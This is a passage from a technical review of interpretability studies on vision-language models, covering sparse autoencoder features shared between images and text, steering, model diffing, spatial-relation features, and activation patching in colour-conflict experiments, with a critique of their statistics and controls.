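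The low error is expected because the researchers trained the adapter to produce it. The match rate is better evidence, because the second term would be just as low if a picture of a dog activated the features for "boat". For Gemma 2 2B with DINOv2 as the encoder, the match rate roughly tripled on average. It was only slightly lower on sketches, paintings and clip art (0.58) than on ordinary images (0.63).

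The two papers agree about Gemma and disagree only about how far its pattern generalises. The delay appeared in Gemma with all three encoders, so the choice of encoder doesn't explain it. The extra loss term explains why alignment can be immediate. The contrast between Gemma and Llama is harder to explain because the researchers changed the dictionary along with the language model. The mismatch could come from Llama or from the dictionaries available for it, and repeating the test with a second set of Llama dictionaries would help show which.

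The problem may lie partly in Llama. With DINOv2, the extra term raised Llama's accuracy on GQA from 41.0% to 51.6%, so Llama may use image tokens better when they resemble text. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell slightly on the same test.

### Steering a picture with a text feature

If image tokens share features with text, a direction learned from text should change how the model describes a picture. The VISTA paper illustrates this with a description that changes from "a running dog" to "a running cat" when the researchers edit the patches that show the dog. They tested this on 100 everyday photographs, each with a known object. In the first three layers, they either subtracted the object's text direction from the patches over it or added the direction of a different object. A language model scored each new description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the description included invented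 details, and 2 if it worked and the rest was accurate.

The table shows the average scores for Gemma 2 2B. I-JEPA is a vision model that learned by predicting hidden parts of images.

| Encoder | Removal, ordinary adapter | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary adapter | Replacement, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

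With DINOv2 and VISTA, the edits usually worked. The model described a cat on a couch as a dog on a couch, and still mentioned the pillow in the picture. Removing a concept was less precise, and subtracting "cat" led the model to describe a person on the couch instead. Still, these results are good evidence that Gemma can use a direction learned from text at the image positions.

The ordinary adapter with DINOv2 is a useful control, because the same edits had almost no effect on it. But this comparison may exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers used the same steering strength throughout and the ordinary adapter may produce longer vectors.

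VISTA also aligned CLIP's image tokens with the text dictionary, but steering got slightly worse, so a good fit with the dictionary doesn't guarantee control over the answer. The paper attributes this to where features fire. The token on which an object's feature fired most strongly lay inside the object's outline 92.7% of the time for DINOv2 and 20.1% for CLIP. Steering every CLIP token instead of a few changed the output, but the result was unrelated to the picture. For example, an attempt to turn a cat on a sofa into a dog produced a person in a blue jacket by a fence.

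The figure for CLIP may not contradict Neo and colleagues' finding that LLaVA 1.5, which also uses CLIP, usually stops mentioning an object when its patches are removed, because the localisation test considers only the strongest token. If a few background tokens carry information about the whole scene, one of them could be the strongest even when the object's patches hold most of the information the model uses.

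Rajaram and colleagues steered every image token in LLaVA-NeXT, so the choice of positions can't explain why directions derived from class names did no better than random ones. Vectors derived from images worked at the same positions, so the tokens were steerable. LLaVA-NeXT's developers trained its adapter without a dictionary loss, and the failure of the class-name directions resembles the poor results of the ordinary adapters in the table. Ordinary visual training evidently doesn't make image tokens encode concepts the same way text does, at least in the early and middle layers where steering is effective.

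### Dictionaries that split by modality

Another approach is to train one dictionary on images and text together and see whether its features fire on both. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) did this with the final outputs of CLIP. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, cite several studies in which many features fired only on images or only on text, even though CLIP should be an easy case because it gives a picture and its caption similar vectors.

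A sparse autoencoder can learn separate features for pictures and captions of dogs even when the model has a shared "dog" direction. Suppose the three coordinates of a vector stand for "dog", "is an image" and "is text". A picture of a dog is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the caption "a dog" is (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.64, so they are clearly similar. A dictionary with the three coordinates as its features needs two active features for each vector, while a dictionary with one feature for dog pictures and another for dog captions needs only one. Sparsity therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the picture and the caption share no features.

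Kaushik and colleagues prove that a split of this kind is avoidable. If every picture is sufficiently similar to its caption, and a split dictionary rebuilds all the vectors with *K* active features each, then another dictionary can rebuild them with *K* + 1 and give every pair some overlap in active features. But the new dictionary may need an extra feature for every pair in the data, so the proof doesn't show that a shared dictionary of reasonable size exists.

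Their remedy is to train on pairs and add a group-sparse loss. With *z* for the picture's activations and *w* for the caption's, the loss is

L_group = Σ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

A feature that fires at 1 on both the image and the text adds √2, or about 1.41, to the group loss, while two different features that each fire at 1 on only one of them add 2. The ordinary L1 penalty would be 2 in both cases, so only the group loss favors shared features. Kaushik and colleagues also give images and text separate offsets, which can absorb parts such as "is an image". During training, they hide the same random set of features from both members of a pair, so both must be represented with the remaining features.

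To measure the effect, they classified images by comparing each image's feature activations with those of the class names, instead of using CLIP's original vectors. This can only work if images and class names activate some of the same features.

| Vectors compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of a standard TopK dictionary | 65.7% | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| Features with group loss | 80.8% | 52.6% | 35.4% |
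| Features with group loss and masking | 84.2% | 55.4% | 37.3% |
| Original CLIP vectors | 91.6% | 68.7% | 68.6% |

The remedy recovers most of the loss on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but little of it on ImageNet, which has 1,000. With 32 active features per vector, the dictionary may lose the detail that separates similar classes. The standard dictionary's 65.7% on CIFAR-10 shows that its split was far from complete, since a full split would make this kind of classification impossible.

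A split dictionary can also mislead people who name features by finding the most similar word. Kaushik and colleagues trained a probe to detect blond hair and listed the features whose directions best matched the probe. The names included "cactus" and "polar bear" with the standard dictionary, but were mostly phrases about blond women and girls with the new one.

The work above concerns CLIP's final output. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) studied the residual stream of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a full multimodal model. Most features there fired on both images and text in a recognisable way. But when a language model compared summaries of each feature's images and text, it found a consistent meaning for only about a third of them. A feature that fires on both images and text therefore needn't stand for the same concept in each.

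Liao and colleagues suspected that the problem was on the visual side, where a feature for a bench might also fire on the surrounding grass. They divided each picture into regions by joining patches that are close together and attend to one another. They then added two penalties to the dictionary's training. One discourages a feature from firing in several regions, and the other encourages the patches within a region to use the same few features. The last two columns below give the product of the rates, which is the share of all interpretable features that are both multimodal and consistent.

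| Layer | Consistent among multimodal features, standard | The same, structured | Consistent among all features, standard | The same, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.4% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 32.7% | 36.6% | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| 15 | 32.2% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 14.1% |
| 20 | 30.8% | 31.9% | 20.2% | 17.5% |

Consistency rose by 1 to 4 percentage points, but far fewer features remained multimodal. At layer 10, the multimodal share fell from 77.0% to 48.2%. As a result, consistent shared features became less common at three of the four layers. The structured penalties may help produce cleaner image features, but they don't seem to bring images and text much closer together.

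### Training on images and text

A dictionary trained on both text and images may describe the model better than one trained on text alone, even if many features are not shared. Lou and colleagues, whose text-only dictionaries failed on Chameleon's image tokens, report that the reconstruction loss of their multimodal dictionaries on multimodal models was 38.3% of the text-only dictionaries' loss. Their multimodal dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT also reconstructed the vectors of Mistral-7B, the text model LLaVA-NeXT started from, better than a text-only dictionary did. But on LLaVA-NeXT it used about twice as many active features as the text-only dictionary, which makes a lower error easier to achieve.

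They also trained one text-only dictionary on Mistral and another on LLaVA-NeXT, and the two had almost the same loss on every task. Visual training seems to have left most of the text features in place.

Lou and colleagues used the shared features to choose training data. For each feature, they took the image tokens and text tokens on which it fired most strongly and measured how similar their vectors were. They scored each training example by adding up these similarities for its active features. LLaVA-NeXT scored 104.2 on LLaVA-Bench when trained on the top 20% of a set of human preferences, higher than when trained on the full set. A simpler rule, which counts the features that fire on both an image token and a text token, reached 108.2 with half the data. Such features evidently help identify good examples, but an existing filter that uses no sparse autoencoder did about as well, so the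 result is weak evidence that the shared features themselves make the examples good.

### What visual training changed

If most text features survive visual training, the few that change may be the interesting ones. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) look for them by comparing a dictionary before and after that training. Their method, MMDiff, follows *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), which was the first to compare dictionaries this way for a multimodal model. Batra and colleagues applied MMDiff to LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B, which use language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

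Batra and colleagues start with a dictionary for the original text model and continue to train it on the multimodal model's vectors, using 50,000 pictures with questions. Each feature keeps its number in the new dictionary, so they can measure how far its direction has turned. They train only at the text positions, which receive information from the image through attention. When they included the image tokens, directions in the early layers turned much further. They attribute this to the gap between the adapter's output and ordinary text vectors, which fits the early mismatch in Gemma.

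A feature counts as adapted if its direction is among the 25% that turned most and it fires on questions with pictures. These two criteria leave 5% to 20% of the dictionary, depending on the model. A further comparison finds the adapted features for a given task, such as reading signs, by measuring how often each feature fires on questions about that task and on general questions. A feature that fires on 8% of tokens in the first set and 2% in the second would pass. A feature must also keep firing when a neutral request replaces the question, which rules out a feature for the word "sign".

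Next, they tested the features by removing their directions at the text positions, in every layer:

y ← y − (y · v)v

where *v* is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. This is a stronger edit than setting the feature to zero. In the tomato dictionary from the first section, the vector (1.2, 1.6) activates only "tomato", so setting "red" to zero changes nothing. Removing the direction of "red" turns the vector into (0, 1.6) and damages "tomato" as well. The results therefore show that the model uses a direction, but not that it uses only that one feature.

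Batra and colleagues tested whether the comparison of dictionaries is necessary by trying several selection rules on PaliGemma 2. The target task was answering questions about spatial relations, and the table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Features removed | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fire more on the target task | −15.1 | −25.9 |
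| Also adapted | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Also pass the neutral-request test | −12.3 | −0.1 |

The comparison largely confines the damage to the target task, because without it the method picks directions that the model needs for everything. The third row is puzzling, because the neutral-request test only removes candidates, which shouldn't make the remaining ones more effective. Presumably each rule ranks different features highest.

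The method also worked on other tasks in PaliGemma 2. Removing a single feature for written text lowered accuracy on the matching type of question by 16.9 points on average, while accuracy on general questions changed by at most 1.6 points. For harmful requests that depend on a picture, removing the top feature in each of six categories reduced the rate of unsafe answers by 18 to 28 points. The average reduction across all 1,061 candidate features was 9.7 points. Removing some candidates reduced unsafe answers only because the model stopped producing sensible text, and the researchers had to filter these out.

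For comparison, they trained a dictionary for LLaVA-MORE from scratch on the same data. Removing its ten top-ranked spatial features raised accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with a drop of 10.1 points for MMDiff's. The new dictionary may still have contained useful features that a better ranking would have found, because the ten selected all came from one early layer and fired on every spatial question.

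A feature's direction can also change for reasons unrelated to vision. The original dictionaries were trained on general text, while the new training data consists of short questions. Further training the dictionary on the same questions with the original text model would show how much of the change comes from the wording alone. Batra and colleagues do have evidence that the selected features depend on the image, because the features' activation fell when they changed the picture and kept the text. In PaliGemma 2, most of the selected spatial features also mattered more after the last stage of visual training than before it.

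## Spatial relations and question types

Batra and colleagues built on an earlier search for spatial features in LLaVA-MORE, a model that combines CLIP with Llama 3.1 8B. A relation such as "left of" is harder to locate than an object such as a dog or a pencil, because it isn't contained in any single image patch and it involves whichever two objects the question names.

Position information seems to start out spread over the picture. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures of two coloured squares. It replaced image tokens with tokens from a picture that showed the squares in the opposite order, so each square kept its colour but its vectors came from the other side. The model's answer switched when the replacement covered a whole strip of the picture, but not reliably when it covered only the squares. The background tokens therefore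 carry part of the left-right order.

Later, the model attaches positions to the words of the question. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) averaged the vectors at an object's name over many objects in the same place to get a "spatial ID" for that place. This worked in 11 models. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) notes that manipulating the IDs changes the locations the model assigns to objects. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) cites experiments that patched states between pictures and their mirror images in Qwen3-VL-4B. The results indicate that the model gets relations from the question's tokens rather than directly from the image tokens.

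### Removing relations from LLaVA-MORE

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* selects from more than a million features across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using steps that Batra and colleagues later reused. It keeps features that changed during visual training, fire more on spatial questions, and still fire when a neutral request replaces the question. But one of the neutral requests was "Describe the positions of objects in the image", which is also about space, so a feature that means "this prompt asks about locations" would pass.

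They then removed one feature's direction at a time from the vectors at the text positions and left the image tokens unchanged. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from what the model does with the visual input at the text positions. The test used yes-or-no questions, with spatial ones from a set of photographs called Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR) and general ones from VQAv2. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the 11 features.

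| Relation | Spatial questions tested | Change on spatial questions | Change on general questions | Random features, spatial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 341 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Across from | 94 | −13.3 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Below | 277 | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Left of | 210 | −10.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| At the right side of | 480 | −10.0 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
| At the back of | 94 | −5.9 | −0.7 | −1.1 |

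The paper summarises the losses as 9 to 16 points on spatial questions and at most 1 point on general ones, although its full list includes a spatial loss of only 5.9 points. The average probability, presumably of the right answer, fell by at most 0.10, so many of the answers that changed were probably only slightly more likely than the alternatives to begin with.

The last column shows a control in which the researchers removed random features from the same layer. Batra and colleagues reprint ten of the 11 control figures but describe them as the effect of removing the *spatial* feature on questions about non-spatial relations such as "wears". The original description fits the numbers better, because each figure corresponds to a whole number of questions in that feature's spatial test set, such as a loss of 2 of 210 questions for "left of".

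This control shows that removing a random direction does little harm, but it doesn't match the size of the edit. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space accounts for, on average, 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length, and a feature that responds to spatial questions probably accounts for much more. A fairer comparison would use random features matched for how often and how strongly they fire, as in Hoang and colleagues' experiments.

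Batra and colleagues also tried strengthening spatial features, using a version of PaliGemma 2 from before its last stage of training. An ordinary steering vector at one layer raised accuracy by an average of 9.0 points across ten relations. Steering at several layers raised it by 10.8 points, and adding the feature's own direction brought the gain to 12.6, so the feature itself contributed only about 1.8 points. The feature could be added at three strengths, and if the researchers used the test questions to pick the best one, 1.8 points is an overestimate.

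### How far the ranking inflates the losses

The main results table in the LLaVA-MORE study ranks features by the loss they caused. Measured losses include chance variation, which usually inflates the loss of the top-ranked feature. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiment design, uses the term "winner's curse" for this tendency to overestimate effects that were chosen for being large. Using new test questions doesn't prevent it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting model leaderboards selects for favourable noise along with ability.

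*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the expected excess for the best-measured of *K* candidates. Leaving out errors that all candidates share, it is

excess = (share of variance due to chance) × (standard deviation of the measured effects) × κ

where κ is how many standard deviations the highest of *K* random draws lies above the mean, on average. For 11 draws, κ is about 1.6. The 11 reported losses have a standard deviation of about 3 points. Chance matters a good deal here because some of the test sets are small. The loss of 13.3 points for "across from" amounts to 12 or 13 answers out of 94, and could easily be 3 or 4 points off. Over all 11 features, chance accounts for at least 40% or so of the variance. The excess is then about 0.4 × 3 × 1.6, or 2 points, which would bring the top loss from 15.5 down to about 13.5.

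This assumes that the researchers tested only these 11 features. Batra and colleagues count 711 candidate spatial features in the same model. If the 11 were the top results from a search of all 711, the excess could reach about 6 points. That would still leave more than 9 of the 15.5 points, so the ranking inflates the top figures but probably doesn't fully account for them.

The test questions may inflate the losses further, because the researchers built each test set from the feature's strongest examples. If the sets consist mainly of questions that activate the feature most strongly, removing the feature would do less harm on ordinary questions about the same relation. However, three features share a set of 846 questions, so the strongest examples may only have determined which relation to test.

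The remedy is to rank features on one set of questions and measure the loss on another. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) did this with four text models in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. Features chosen by their estimated effect on the output caused larger changes on new prompts than features chosen by how closely their activation tracked the answer. Ranking by effect is therefore a good way to find features, as long as the reported effect is measured on new questions.

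Selection also complicates a comparison of PaliGemma 2 before and after its last stage of training. Removing ten spatial features lowered scores by 12.3 points on average in the finished model but only 3.2 points in the earlier version. Batra and colleagues infer that the last stage strengthened these features' role. But they had ranked the features by their effect in the finished model, so we should expect smaller effects in any other version. The largest difference was for "right side of", where the drop grew from 2.1 to 30.6 points, which is probably too much for selection alone to explain.

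### A probe for the question type

In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou (2026) selected features by task in Qwen3-VL-8B. The pictures show coloured shapes on a small grid, and there are seven types of question, including counting, comparison and spatial relations. A linear probe classified questions by type with 99.37% accuracy at layer 21 of 36, compared with about 34% in the first layers. Zhou concluded that layer 21 was the best place to intervene and trained a dictionary of 32,768 features there, with 32 active per token.

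The probe's input was the average of the vectors at all positions, including those of the question. Zhou wrote the questions from templates, so counting questions contain phrases such as "how many" and comparisons contain words such as "more" or "fewer". The probe can therefore succeed using the wording alone. Training it on shuffled labels brought accuracy down to chance, which rules out memorising but not reliance on wording. Running the same questions without the pictures would be a better check.

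The image comes before the question in Zhou's prompt, so the image tokens can't contain information about what the question asks. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) uses this order in the same model by storing the model's state up to the last image token and recomputing only the text. Pattern questions are the one exception among the seven types, because their pictures include a panel of coloured tiles. If the types are equally common, a classifier that saw only the pictures could recognise the pattern questions and guess the rest, with about 29% accuracy. Nearly all of the 99% must therefore come from the text positions.

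Zhou's interventions, however, change only the image tokens, so the features they affect can depend on what is in the picture but not on the type of question. Zhou's main example is a "pattern detector" that fires on the coloured tiles, but it may simply be a feature for tiles.

### Doubling one set and halving two

Zhou built a Pattern set from features that fire more on one task than on the others, and a Global set from features that separate reasoning from plain captioning. In the notation used above, the edit at each image token is

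h′ = h + Σ (s − 1) zⱼDⱼ

where the sum runs over the selected features and *s* is the scale. If a feature has an activation of 2, a scale of 2 raises it to 4, a scale of 0.5 lowers it to 1 and a scale of 0 removes it. A scale of 1 changes nothing. The table gives the test results at layer 21.

| Features | Scale | Effect under the formula | Change in accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
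| Pattern set | 2 | Doubled | +0.37 points | 11.4% |
| Both sets | 0.5 | Halved | −1.71 points | 14.9% |
| Pattern set | 0 | Removed | Not given | 57.0% |
| Both sets | 0 | Removed | Not given | 77.0% |

Zhou interprets the second row as a failure to combine features, in which amplifying one set helps but activating both together causes interference. Under the formula, however, the joint intervention weakened both sets, and a small loss from weakening useful features is unsurprising. Zhou chose 0.5 to make the joint edit as large as the edit that doubles the Pattern set, but the joint edit subtracts from the features, while the doubling edit adds to them.

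The gain from doubling is also uncertain. It was 1.03 points on the training questions, from which Zhou had selected the features, 0.50 on the validation questions, and 0.22 on the full set of 1,500 test questions. More than 150 test answers changed, for a net gain of about 3 correct answers, which could easily be chance. The effects were clearer on NLVR2, a benchmark of statements about pairs of photographs, where doubling the Pattern set gained 2.5 points and halving both sets lost 6.3.

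Zhou attributes the joint loss to the two sets pointing in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.33), so that their sum collapses and leaves mostly noise. This conflicts with the choice of scale. If half of the combined vector is as long as the whole Pattern vector, the combined vector must be about twice as long, which is also the ratio given in the paper's appendix.

The code may not have followed the formula. In a separate test at layer 10, accuracy fell by 16 points at a scale of 1, where the formula leaves every vector unchanged. Zhou reports using the same dictionary for all interventions, so perhaps the code replaced vectors at layer 10 with reconstructions from a dictionary trained on layer 21. If the code also dropped the reconstruction error at layer 21, the results there reflect both the scaling and the loss of that error. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that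 amplifying both sets fails.

The figures for complete removal look more impressive, but they are hard to interpret because Zhou gives no result for removing random features that are equally active. Removing the Pattern set, which is less than 0.5% of the dictionary (fewer than 164 features), changed 57% of the answers. Only 32 features are active on any token, so a small set of frequently active ones could make up much of the vector. The control for scaling is not reassuring either, because at a scale of 0.5 permuted sets changed 14.7% of answers, about as many as the real ones.

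A model that had lost the ability to answer would produce similar numbers. Five of the seven question types have yes-or-no answers, and random guessing would change half of those and most of the others, or about 60% in total. The 57% could therefore mean the model was guessing. The 77% is higher than guessing would produce, perhaps because some outputs no longer contained a valid option. Accuracy after the removal and results on an unrelated task would help distinguish these possibilities.

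### Whether effects add up

Text models provide better evidence on combining features. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active features for a prompt, removed random subsets and measured the change in the model's behaviour. They then fitted an additive model, which gives each feature one fixed effect and sums the effects. It ranked new subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for every pair of features raised this to 0.996.

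Steering was much less predictable. When Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 steering directions to Llama 3.1 8B, the additive model's rank correlation was only 0.587, or 0.779 with pairwise terms. The effect of each direction alone is thus a poor guide to their combined effect. Removal is closer to additive, and removing only half of each feature's contribution improved the additive model's ranking of subsets in eight of nine settings. Zhou's joint loss may therefore be no more than the sum of two smaller losses. Halving each set separately would test this.

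Some features seem to act as substitutes for each other. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) subtracted three feature directions from a small Qwen text model. Subtracting any one of them left recipes and instructions intact, but subtracting all three produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs. Random directions that distorted the vectors equally produced it in 6 of 2,400. This is a better control than random features of unknown size, though the random directions also made the text less varied. The edits were very large, so the results may reflect pushing the model far from its normal states rather than what it needs these features for.

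In a follow-up paper, *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026), Zhou offers a theory of why joint steering should fail. In the tomato dictionary from the first section, adding "red" (1, 0) and "round" (0, 1) gives (1, 1). Its dot product with "tomato" (0.6, 0.8) is 1.4, higher than its dot product with "red" or "round", so "tomato" would activate too. With many features, some of these overlaps are positive and some are negative, but ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so they no longer cancel the positive ones. For normally distributed interference with standard deviation σ, the remaining interference averages σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The theory predicts that joint steering fails sooner when features are correlated, and Zhou reports this pattern for features from CLEVR, a collection of artificial scenes. The theory is about *adding* features, so an experiment that halves them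 can't support it.

### Selective effects and large effects

Removing features can have a large effect on spatial questions because it damages something that every answer needs. Batra and colleagues compared rules for selecting which features to remove. Removing features chosen only because they fire more on spatial questions harmed answers to those questions slightly more than removing the full selection did. But it harmed answers to general questions even more, while removing the full selection left them almost unaffected. Only the full selection therefore gives good evidence that the removed directions matter especially for spatial questions. Zhou's 57% and 77% have no such comparison, so they could reflect either general damage or an effect specific to spatial questions.

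Selectivity can mislead if the comparison task is harder to disrupt. The model may be less certain of its answers to spatial questions, and mild general damage would then affect those questions first. This explanation is less likely, at least for PaliGemma 2, because the simpler rule's results show that general questions are also easy to disrupt with the wrong directions.

The evidence for individual relations is weaker. Researchers in both studies tested each feature on its own relation and on general questions. For PaliGemma 2, Batra and colleagues also report that removing a spatial feature changed accuracy on non-spatial relations by at most about 1.5 points. But neither study tested a feature on other *spatial* relations. Removing the "left of" direction might reduce accuracy on "above" questions just as much, in which case the feature would represent spatial comparison in general. The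 narrower name would be justified only if removing either direction did not reduce accuracy on the other relation.

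## Blue bananas and absent objects

The earlier toy model answers "yellow" to a blue picture because its fixed preference for yellow outweighs the blue it has read. Real models make the same mistake with objects of an unusual colour. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that calls a blue banana yellow fails to detect the colour, or detects it but still gives the usual answer. They studied ten models and concluded that these detect the colour well but go wrong when choosing between the picture and what they learned from text. The evidence that the colour reaches the language model is fairly good, but the evidence about where the choice happens is much weaker, because the main intervention would have worked at any layer.

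### Is the colour there?

The pictures come from Visual-Counterfact, a dataset of everyday objects edited to have the wrong colour or size. For each of 493 recoloured objects, the researchers asked about the colour and compared each model's final scores for the colour in the picture and the object's usual colour. The colour in the picture usually scored higher, with rates ranging from 58% of objects for InternVL2-8B to 96% for LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL-72B. The size results are less reliable. When the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of which was bigger, the results agreed only about half the time, which suggests that the models were partly reacting to a keyword.

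How often a model follows the picture also depends on what contradicts it. LLaVA-NeXT preferred the picture's colour in 82% of these cases. But *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* reports that a model from the same family followed the picture only 9.2% of the time when a sentence in the prompt contradicted it. Qwen2.5-VL followed the picture 80.7% of the time in the same test.

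Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used the logit lens at the answer position to track the two colour scores across layers. They define the crossover as the first layer at which the picture's colour takes a stable lead. On average, the crossover came 36% of the way through DeepSeek-Janus and 71% of the way through Qwen2-VL-7B.

They then checked whether the wrong answers came from weaker perception. For each object, they measured the distance between the model's vectors for the recoloured and original pictures, at a layer three quarters of the way to the crossover. If the model had barely registered the blue, the two vectors should be close together. The average distance for correct answers, divided by the average for wrong answers, was between 0.81 and 1.20 in all ten models. The difference was statistically significant in four models, and in three of those the distance was larger for the wrong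 answers. In the fourth, LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was smaller, so weak perception may explain some of that model's 33 errors.

A large distance shows that the model represents the pictures differently, but not necessarily because of their colour, so the researchers also trained linear probes. They report the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. In the seven smaller models, the AUC was already above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the network and about 0.99 or higher halfway through. The probes were also about equally confident in right and wrong cases.

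It isn't clear what these probes detect, because an AUC needs two classes and the dataset has many colours. Perhaps the probes learned to tell edited pictures from originals, which might only require detecting a slightly unnatural look. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues list probes "trained on specific attribute labels" as a better test for the future. In LLaVA-NeXT, the early probe's average confidence was 0.517 in right cases and 0.521 in wrong ones. These values are almost equal, but both are also close to 0.5, the level of chance.

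Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested the same idea without a classifier. They used pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, which three small models from the Qwen and Gemma families almost always miscounted. They trained a separate network to redraw pictures from the image tokens in each model's last layer. They trained it only on ordinary photographs, so nothing in its training would lead it to add a fifth leg. Two people then counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the unusual number in 93.4% to 97.8% of them, depending on the model.

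This is strong evidence that the image tokens still encode the extra leg. But a model can preserve the shape of five legs without counting them, and in this experiment people did the counting. Colour is simpler because there is little left to compute once the model has represented it. The redrawing also can't show that the model uses the leg, and there is no later layer to read it from the last layer's image tokens.

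### A correlation between two versions of one number

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also compared the seven smaller models. Across these models, success rate had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the gap between a model's two colour scores at the last layer, but only 0.198 with the strength of its encoding, measured by the distance between vectors. They take this as evidence that the outcome depends on the final competition between the two colours and not on perception.

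The first correlation follows almost from the definitions. A case counts as a success when the gap is positive, meaning that the picture's colour has the higher score at the last layer. The average gap would therefore correlate strongly with the success rate whatever caused the gap, just as a football team's average goal difference correlates with the share of matches it wins.

The second correlation is too uncertain to support a conclusion. With seven models, a measured value of 0.198 is compatible with anything from about −0.65 to 0.83. Vector lengths also differ greatly between models, and the distances vary 47-fold, so a larger distance in one model doesn't mean it detects colour better than another. The comparisons of right and wrong cases *within* each model avoid this problem and are better evidence.

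Studies disagree on the effect of scale. In this study, larger models followed the picture more often in two families. The rate rose from 58% to 87% for InternVL2 and from 75% to 96% for Qwen2-VL, but stayed at 91% for LLaVA-1.5. *Bigger Is Not Better* reports the opposite across six model families and three benchmarks, with larger models relying more on associations learned from text. Both studies find that visual information is present throughout the language model, but *Bigger Is Not Better* traces the problem to the early layers, where it finds that the usual answer is already fixed before the model incorporates the image. To fix this, it proposes adding a sparse autoencoder between the vision encoder and the adapter.

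### What replacing the tokens shows

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested for causes with activation patching. They ran each model on the blue banana and on an ordinary yellow one, with the same question. They then copied the vectors at one layer near the crossover from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run, and counted how often the answer changed from the picture's colour to the usual one. The table gives the number of changed answers out of 100 for six of the nine models.

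| Model | All positions | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Patching only the answer position changed 0 to 1% of answers. The researchers conclude that the layers near the crossover cause the decision, and that patching the last position, a standard method for text models, fails for multimodal ones.

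The first column can't support a claim about any particular layer. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's vectors. If we replace all of those vectors with the donor's, every later layer does exactly what it did in the donor run, and the model starts its answer as if it had been given the yellow banana. This would happen at layer 2 just as it would at layer 20. The rates are below 100% because the model sometimes answered "yellow" even before the replacement, or because the answer changed to some third word.

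The image-only column is more informative. When only the image tokens are switched from blue to yellow at that layer, the answer usually becomes "yellow", so later layers must still be getting the colour from those tokens. By the definition of the place of decision, this is evidence that the answer is not yet settled at that layer, since changing the image tokens still changes it. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the image tokens alone reproduced only 57 of the 82 changes, so some of the colour information had probably moved to the text positions by then.

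The failure at the answer position can also be explained by the choice of layer. In the paper's illustrated examples, the patches are at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 19 in InternVL2 and layer 18 in Qwen2-VL. These are about two layers before the average crossovers, at layers 13.5, 21.2 and 19.8, where the picture's colour usually takes the lead at the answer position. Patching this position in the toy model also fails before layer 10, which copies the colour across. Even if some colour information has already arrived, later layers can read "blue" from the image tokens again and undo the patch. Patching the answer position at each layer would have shown when it starts to affect the answer.

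Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found that no patch moved an answer towards the picture's colour, and they took this as a sign that the mechanism works in one direction. But the experiment had no way to produce such a change, because every donor was a picture of an object in its usual colour, and a yellow banana can't supply "blue".

More seriously, the patches start from runs in which the model answered correctly and make the answer wrong by inserting activations from a run on a different picture. They don't explain why the model sometimes answers "yellow" when it is shown the blue banana. To explain this error, the donor and receiver runs should both show the blue banana and differ only in the model's answer.

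### Two questions about one picture

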